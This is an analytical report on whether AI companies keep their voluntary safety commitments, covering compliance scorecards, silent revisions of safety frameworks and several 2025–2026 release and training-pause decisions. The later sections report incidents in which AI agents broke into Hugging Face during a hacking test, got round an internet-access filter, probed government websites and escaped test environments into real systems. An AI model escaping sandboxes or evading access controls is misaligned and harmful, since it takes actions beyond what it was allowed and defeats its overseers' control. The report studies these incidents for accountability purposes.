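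For example, one security indicator covered the signatories' promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company needed a public document showing that it did this. OpenAI and Microsoft each got the point for describing a secure research environment with access controls. Anthropic had described tools for managing access in its safety framework but had not specifically stated that it restricted access to the weights, so it got zero. Amazon also got zero, because the researchers found nothing from it on the subject.

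The zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence, not that they found Anthropic had broken its promise. It would be surprising if any Anthropic employee could copy the company's most valuable asset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements and that a detailed description could help a thief. They add that at least one company earned each security point, which suggests that the others could disclose more.

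A zero is much closer to a broken promise under the commitment on public reporting, because there the companies did promise to publish reports that included red-teaming results. Amazon reported that people inside and outside the company had red-teamed its Nova models, but not what they found, and it got zero. Amazon might still reply that Nova was not powerful enough to be covered by the July 2023 text.

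The points can mislead as well. Fourteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They came to doubt whether promises as vague as "protecting children" mean much.

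### Scoring the frameworks themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, examined companies' promises in more detail. The researchers scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has defined the most risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths from chemical weapons. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all of it.

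Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A fairer comparison may be with a framework that combined AI companies' best existing provision on every criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

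A company could raise its score by rewriting its framework and changing nothing else. The SaferAI researchers warn that a company may take precautions it never publishes, or publish commitments it doesn't follow. Rankings can therefore change when an assessor looks beyond the frameworks. On the text of their frameworks alone, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20%) because it had made more explicit commitments on matters such as monitoring a model after release. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers research and other safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

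The same paper lists six companies that had not published a framework despite promising to do so under the Seoul commitments. They include Mistral, the leading French developer, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The original signatories' deadline was the summit in France in February 2025. Anyone can check for this failure without a scoring system by looking for the published framework.

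### Two broader indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about the large models that other products depend on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to a model's effects on its users. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

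Part of the fall since 2024 may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers revised many indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some information did disappear. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The earlier rise is fairly good evidence that a scorecard can itself change what companies publish, since much of the new information appeared only when the researchers asked for it. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports in a standard format, instead of relying on what was already public. Every company they had also scored in 2023 released something new, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The 2025 scores suggest that the effect may not have lasted.

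The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader still. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral, which releases models that users can download and modify, came last. It responded that the assessment did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

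These grades don't measure whether companies keep their promises. The experts could weight the indicators however they liked, and the indicators cover very different things. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence development, though most companies had never promised to support such a ban.

The index is more useful for its findings on who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. None of these companies has shown outsiders a release check that its own leadership cannot bypass, which Callon would call an obligatory passage point.

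The institute uses companies' official reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that their reports are truthful. Better scoring can't solve this problem without the standardised external audits that Bengio and colleagues found to be missing. For most of what the frameworks promise, even excellent published evidence therefore rests on the company's own word.

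### Grok 4 and its missing model card

Outsiders can tell without an audit when a company has broken a promise to publish a report. The SaferAI researchers give xAI's model Grok 4 as their example of poor follow-through.

Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that xAI promised at Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments. According to the SaferAI researchers, the company had also committed in its own framework to share evaluation results. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's customer catalogue page, *Grok 4*. It published no system card, which xAI and some other companies call a model card.

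xAI representatives did not answer when Nolan asked whether a card existed or would be published. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes him conceding that Google and OpenAI also had problems, but arguing that they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings. Without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Marks or Hendrycks was right about xAI's testing, or whether the tests were any good.

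xAI eventually published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's release and the same day as the company's revised framework. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes the card as xAI's first. The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so xAI could argue that it kept its promise late. However, a card is most useful when customers are deciding whether to adopt a model, and in July xAI had given them nothing to base that decision on. Microsoft ran its own tests and found that Grok 4 was less aligned and had a higher risk of harmful content than the other models it had evaluated and offered through the same service.

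xAI has since published cards for later models. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) both refer to the company's own framework. xAI's conduct has therefore moved closer to its promise, which would fit the theory of aspirational talk.

The timing suggests that the promise wasn't the only cause, though. The first card appeared fifteen months after Seoul but only weeks after the public criticism. Duties under the EU's AI Act had also begun to apply to developers of general-purpose models that August. The promise may still have helped, because it let critics accuse xAI of breaking a commitment. But Marks and others relied at least as much on what other laboratories normally do, and they could have made that argument even if xAI had promised nothing in Seoul.

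### Google, OpenAI and the limits of a promise's scope

Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House that they would publish reports, or cards, on major new models covered by the commitments. Nolan notes that both companies released models in 2025 without first publishing cards for them. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March without a card and described that version as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no card for it, saying that it was not a frontier model.

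OpenAI had the better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best existing ones, and OpenAI already sold reasoning models that were stronger than GPT-4.1 on many tasks. The omission departed from industry practice but probably didn't break the commitments.

Google could not easily make the same argument, because it had presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model. Instead, it justified the delay by calling the release "experimental". But members of the public were already using the model, and the label did not change its risks, although testers may well need a trial version to find faults. If a company can postpone a promised report by calling a release experimental, the promise does little to constrain when it releases a model.

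### The pledge that no scorecard caught

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power looks easier to check because it contains a number. Kahn's sources said the team that was promised the computing power received far less, and OpenAI did not comment.

Wang and colleagues' scorecard could not have detected the shortfall. Their rule against using press reports excluded Kahn's article, and the White House text committed companies only to advancing AI safety research, without specifying how much. They applied their rules consistently in giving OpenAI the point for this commitment, but under those rules a company could fall far short of its most specific promise about safety research and still get full credit for a vague one.

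OpenAI could settle most of the remaining doubt, including how much other teams contributed, by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that each team has used on the promised research each year since. Without the first figure, outsiders cannot calculate what 20% would have been.

### Why a perfect score would not show an effect

Even if a company met all 30 of Wang and colleagues' indicators and an auditor confirmed every one, the company might have done the same things without being asked by the White House. For example, Adobe got a point for working with other companies on a technical framework to help people recognise AI-generated content, because it had formed the Content Authenticity Initiative. It founded that coalition in 2019 and signed the White House commitments in September 2023.

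Other points are hardly more informative. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company has to describe its product to attract customers. The researchers also supplemented their manual search with an automated one that covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so it could turn up work finished months before the company signed. That start date was reasonable for a study of compliance, but it makes the scores unsuitable for measuring what the commitments caused.

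Differences between groups of companies don't solve the problem. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The September group had only two months less to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

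An ordinary scorecard shows only how a company scores after signing. To estimate the effect of signing, a researcher would also need the company's score from just before it signed and the scores of similar companies that never signed. Suppose a signatory met 18 indicators in June 2023 and 25 at the end of 2024, while a similar company that did not sign went from 12 to 17. The signatory gained seven indicators and the other company gained five, so the promise might account for two.

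Even the estimate of two assumes that both companies would have improved at the same pace without the promise. A company that expects to improve quickly may be more willing to sign, which would make the promise look more effective than it was. The estimate could also be too low. If customers came to expect safety reports because the signatories published them, companies that had not signed might start publishing them too, which would narrow the measured difference.

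The transparency index allows a very rough version of this comparison, because it covered the same six companies in all three editions. Five of them, including Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. The sixth, AI21 Labs, never signed, and its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Over the same period, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among the six to the bottom two. Amazon, which signed, moved up from the lowest group of companies to the middle one.

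One company that didn't sign is weak evidence, and AI21 Labs sells mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues found that companies of this kind disclose considerably more. The index also covers many subjects that the commitments leave out, and its first edition appeared three months after the July signing, too late for a true baseline. The comparison is still some evidence against the view that the White House commitments made their signatories more open in general.

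A better study would use the companies' different signing dates. Researchers could use archived web pages to score all 16 companies for every quarter from early 2023 and check whether each company's disclosures increased soon after it signed. Apple would be especially useful because it signed a year after the first group. If Apple began publishing more in autumn 2024 while the others stayed level, its signature would be a plausible cause. If all 16 improved together, a shared influence, such as customer pressure or the prospect of new laws, would be more likely.

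Archived pages cannot provide a baseline for decisions that companies never publish, such as how long to test a model or which results would delay its release. An auditor would need to compare the testing schedule and budget that managers approved before the company signed with what the company did at its next release.

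## Version histories: how the commitments themselves change

A company that falls short of a published promise can change its conduct or rewrite the promise. A scorecard easily misses a rewrite because it compares the company's conduct with the text in force on one date. If a lab weakens a rule in March and a researcher scores the lab in June, it can get full marks for meeting the weaker rule.

### Tracing 710 commitments

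To measure how often and how openly companies rewrite their promises, Zhu collected 43 files containing the safety frameworks of twelve developers, along with anything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, which ranged in strength from "must" to "may".

Zhu used a codebook, a fixed set of rules for classifying the text, to label each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or relocated to another document or to a list of recommendations. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it obliged them, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. If the imaginary company with the limit of 50 hacking tasks changed "we will not release" to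 "we aim not to release", that would be a material weakening, but renumbering the paragraph would not be a material change.

Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision alone. This account might be a list of changes, a blog post or a redline (a copy of the text with every edit marked). Zhu classes a change as announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account points to the commitment, or to its general type, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. It described this in its list of changes as "adjusting the update cadence", which is a partial announcement because it left out that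 the discussions could become less frequent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate gives a company no credit for a partial announcement, and the lenient rate gives it full credit.

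Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, went from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found that Anthropic had retained 56, weakened four and added one, so M is 5. Anthropic published a redline that marks all five changes, so the strict and lenient rates are both zero. A reader who sees only the two short summaries published with it can identify three of the changes. She can also learn that the company changed how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not in which direction, so P is 1. The fifth change, to the comparison that determines when an unreleased model must appear in a risk report, is missing from both summaries, so S is 1. Based on the summaries alone, the strict rate is 2/5 (40%) and the lenient rate is 1/5 (20%).

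In its version history, Anthropic (2026) called version 3.1 two minor updates plus some edits for style and clarity. One update clarified that the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research means a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. Even an honest clarification like this can decide whether a rule applies. Suppose AI tools let every researcher do twice as much, but a chip shortage means that models improve only one and a half times as fast. A reader of version 3.0 could have concluded that the company had crossed its threshold, but under version 3.1 it clearly hasn't.

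### What companies changed and what they announced

Companies had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published none. In the eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) were silent on the lenient one. The measures differ on the 134 changes (34%) for which the company named a type of commitment but did not say what had happened to it.

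Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This percentage excludes 173 commitments that companies added. Including them lowers the share to just under half of all material changes. The codebook also classifies a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened, but excluding these cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

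Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure the rates were close, at 33% and 30%. Companies more often mentioned the subject of a weakening without its direction, as Microsoft did, than left it out altogether. Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling, since an organisation that cares about appearances will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. But Zhu doesn't infer intent, and the people who write these accounts may simply be more interested in the additions.

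Some of the less publicized changes mattered. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. It replaced this promise with a clause that made outside evaluation discretionary, and left the change out of its list of twelve. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. It deleted the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a different text but kept the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

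In April 2026, Meta made a larger change, which it disclosed in its list of revisions. It ended its ban on releasing any model it rates as High risk, and may now release such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. A company can therefore have a low rate of silent revisions and still change important promises. The rate does affect what outsiders can hold a company to. California and the EU now require companies to explain their revisions, although a company could probably satisfy either requirement by naming only the general type of change.

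These figures need some caution because Zhu, the only author, wrote the codebook and settled the disputed cases, and no other person classified any of the text independently. Claude language models did much of the first classification and all of the repeat classifications used as checks. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose policy accounted for more of the changes than any other company's. Two further Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on whether each had changed, but agreement on how clearly the company had announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

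The lenient rate is the least certain result. Zhu's re-examination of 249 disputed classifications and a later review lowered it from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. The strict rate falls to 49% if one counts sections of a document instead of single commitments. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

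### The pause pledge and what replaced it

The best-known revision in the collection is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, applied to models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

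Anthropic had started to soften the pledge sixteen months earlier, in version 2.0. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company couldn't yet provide, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classified this as a silent weakening. But under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, Anthropic still promised to pause the training of a sufficiently capable model until it had the required security.

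Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that promise and separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest at the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic recommends that any developer that reaches it make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, test its safeguards and publish reports. It says it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

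Version 3.0 also created new duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because competitors already impose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. An outside expert must review any report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. For now, Anthropic defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

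The company also publishes safety goals that it calls public but not binding, and it has met some of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters against weapons misuse. The target may have helped even though nobody could enforce it, but Anthropic already had a technical plan and moderate confidence of success when it set the target, so the early finish doesn't show how much the target contributed.

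### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Governments had become more interested in competition than in AI safety. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement.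 The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

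The argument about security against states is the most convincing, because a company that promises the impossible must eventually pause permanently or break its promise. The argument about competitors is harder to judge from outside. It may be correct, but a company that simply wanted to keep selling better models would make it too.

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that labs' safety promises are worthless. Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change on the grounds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. In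 the comments, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

Both accounts can be true. If Karnofsky describes the old text correctly, Anthropic followed its own rules in changing it. But employees had described a much firmer promise than the text contained, and anyone who joined the company or held back criticism because of what they said still has grounds for complaint, even if Anthropic had the right to revise the text.

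The dispute was still going in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the dropped pledge in a list of criticisms. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as very strict filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. Those choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but not that the pause pledge caused them.

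### Rules that depend on competitors

Before Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied their safeguards to what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. That September, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds to the risk from competitors' models.

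Anthropic's version contains two promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

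These promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and one of the three has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and can't say that all its competitors are safe. A single careless newcomer could create this situation, even if every established laboratory wanted to be cautious.

Clauses of this kind can also weaken each other. One developer's unguarded release could permit OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, and OpenAI's next model would then add to the existing risk that Google DeepMind measures its own against. Each company could still be complying with its framework. But a promise to match good competitors gives them a reason to invest in safeguards, because they can expect Anthropic to bear similar costs. This works only if each company can check what the others do, which is difficult without standardised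 outside audits.

### Did the old text bind the company?

A cynic would conclude that the pause pledge never bound Anthropic, because the company removed it before keeping it required a sacrifice. Others might conclude almost the opposite, that a company accepts the work and bad publicity of revising a commitment only when it would otherwise have had to comply with it. The same disagreement arises over Google's weapons pledge, which the company dropped in 2025.

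The two views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the company with the 50-task limit would lose $50 million in customers, staff and reputation by dropping the rule. It will keep the rule if complying means a delay that costs $20 million, but drop it if the delay would cost $200 million. A promise that a company can revise therefore still restrains it, as long as the company would lose more by revising the promise than by keeping it. Silent revision matters because a company that can weaken a rule without anyone noticing loses almost nothing by doing so, and the rule then restrains it very little.

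Anthropic's version history contains some signs that its policy constrained the company. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days later than the policy allowed, which suggests that it was tracking its compliance. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The amendment suggests that the standard had practical consequences, since Anthropic would otherwise have had little reason to narrow it. But it also let Anthropic meet the standard with less security than before, around the time the standard first applied.

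Other revisions are poor evidence for either view. Microsoft changed six months to twelve and linked the change to legal requirements, and some edits only correct bad drafting. A company may also tidy up rules about capabilities that nobody expects to matter for years.

The timing of changes would help separate these cases. If companies mostly weaken the thresholds that their next model is about to cross, the old text was probably going to constrain them. If they weaken near and distant thresholds equally often, they are more likely to be tidying the text. Researchers could test this by matching Zhu's list of changes to the test results in system cards. They could also check what a company does after a change. If it soon does something that the old text prohibited, that text probably constrained it. If its conduct stays the same, either the text had no effect or the company has other reasons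 for restraint.

Version 3.0 passes part of the timing test. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before Version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required the company to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. But Anthropic was already publishing such reports voluntarily, so avoiding that duty can't have been much of a reason to rewrite the policy.

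In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had reached the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's statement to investors, which based this determination on what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. Anthropic had clarified the threshold in April, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to it. The company evidently did not use these edits to avoid declaring the threshold crossed. But it had already removed its unconditional promise to pause, so the declaration did not by itself oblige it to stop training.

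Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic later postponed its next training run from November to January, which Amodei called a proactive step. Dropping the pledge therefore did not end restraint at the company. Whether the pledge would have required a longer delay depends on which safeguards the old policy would have demanded by November, which is hard to determine because Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined. The best evidence would be any estimate its staff made before February 2026 of which training runs the old rule would stop, and for how long.

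## Training and release decisions examined one by one

Anthropic's postponed training run is one of five decisions between May 2025 and November 2026 in which a leading laboratory held back a model or put unusual safeguards around it. Enough is public about each decision to compare it with the company's policy at the time. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra involved written thresholds. For the others, it is much less clear that any published rule called for restraint.

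### How to examine a decision

Companies rewrite their policies, so an investigator needs the text in force on the day of the decision, along with the dates of the test results, the announcement and the release. If engineers began building a safeguard a year before the test, they can't have been reacting to the result, though they may have been preparing to comply with the policy.

It also helps to know whether the company cited its policy. A citation is weak evidence that the policy mattered, because a press office can add one to a decision that managers made for other reasons. The absence of a citation is more informative, because a company that gave up revenue to keep a promise has every reason to mention it. If it doesn't, the promise was probably not the reason for the decision.

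The last steps are to ask what the lab gave up by holding back, and whether something other than the commitment, such as the law, a faulty product, a recent accident or fear of scandal, would have led it to act the same way at the same time.

Each decision below counts as effective if the published rule best explains at least part of it. It counts as generic if the company applied or cited a rule that then changed little, and as undetermined if other causes explain the conduct about equally well. No single decision can show a strong effect, because a strong effect has to last.

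### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for models that crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell short of the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, but did not claim that the model had crossed it.

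Anthropic announced the safeguards in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and presented them as a precaution under the policy. Separate models called classifiers checked conversations with Opus 4 as they happened and blocked dangerous help with such weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights, so that stealing such a large file would take a long time.

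These measures followed the text closely, since the ASL-3 standard covered both theft and misuse for weapons. It is unclear whether they would have met the text as it stood a few weeks earlier, because Anthropic had just narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

The safeguards had drawbacks, though they did not prevent a launch. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that an earlier version of the safeguards increased the computing needed to answer customers by 23.7%. The classifiers also refused slightly more harmless requests.

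The main rival explanation for the Opus 4 safeguards is ordinary prudence, because an attack planned with Claude would have damaged Anthropic's reputation whatever it had promised. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 the same day as Opus 4 under the older, lighter standard, after Sonnet 4 had given less help in the trial, so the safeguards followed the test result rather than general caution. But a prudent company with no policy might also have guarded only its more dangerous model.

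Prudence explains less well why the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's policy had included an ASL-3 standard since September 2023, twenty months before any model required it, and its researchers had published their work on the classifiers by early 2025. Less than a week after Anthropic released Opus 4, DeepSeek, which had no published framework, released an updated R1 with weights that anyone could download. R1 was a weaker model, so the comparison is rough. Still, the standard most likely gave Anthropic's engineers a specification to work towards well before the safeguards were needed, and in that sense it was effective.

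### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of hacking capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI must also halt further development until safeguards meet a standard that it writes itself and had not yet written when it published this version in April 2025.

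On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

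On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to rate Critical in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full abilities.

The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI stopped only part of the work. Projects that met the stronger controls could continue, and the largest training run restarted four days before the company declared Astra Critical. OpenAI may still have complied, because the framework did not require it to wait once its safeguards met the standard. But OpenAI set that standard and judged its own safeguards against it in less than a month.

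Outsiders don't know whether Astra would have launched earlier without the pauses. The restrictions on hacking functions are easier to count as a cost, since security companies would presumably have paid for those functions.

A recent accident, rather than the framework, could explain OpenAI's pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes the pause as a response to that attack. After such an attack, a company would be nervous about releasing a model that was even better at hacking, whether or not it had a framework.

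The dates are weak evidence that the framework contributed to the pause. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents by 20 July, but it announced the pause in Astra work on 7 August, when it also said the model might be Critical. If fear had been the only cause, the pause might have come sooner. But OpenAI may have needed those weeks to find out what had gone wrong and decide which work was safe to continue.

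OpenAI's next pause was reported as a response to accidents and had no visible connection to a threshold. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

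Anthropic reacted to accidents in a similar way. NDTV reports that four Anthropic models escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The company then suspended some hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. If accidents alone can stop training at both companies, OpenAI might have done much the same in August without the Critical threshold.

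### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar decision, without a hacking threshold, four months before OpenAI's warning about Astra. In April 2026, it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a tool as good.

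Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos. The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and sabotage by AI models. Anthropic assessed Mythos under the policy and found nothing that barred a release, and it stated in the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the policy. The policy had only a generic effect on this decision.

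Amodei has since presented the decision as a large sacrifice. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that he defended the company's record in October by saying it had held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, adds that he counted from February to June and said Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That count is generous, because it begins about two months before the April announcement and any laboratory needs some time to test a new model and prepare its launch. Caution may have added closer to two months than four.

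Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit the launch, which could have applied even if nobody at the company had been worried. It charged its partners five times the price of its previous best model, which suggests that Mythos was expensive to run, and it may not have had enough chips to serve everyone. News that a model was too dangerous to sell was also good publicity. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got past the limits on the day of the announcement.

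The Mythos decision makes it harder to credit OpenAI's framework with the restrictions on Astra. Both companies had a model with dangerous hacking skills and both limited access to those skills, although only OpenAI had a published threshold for them. OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra's release in some way even without the threshold.

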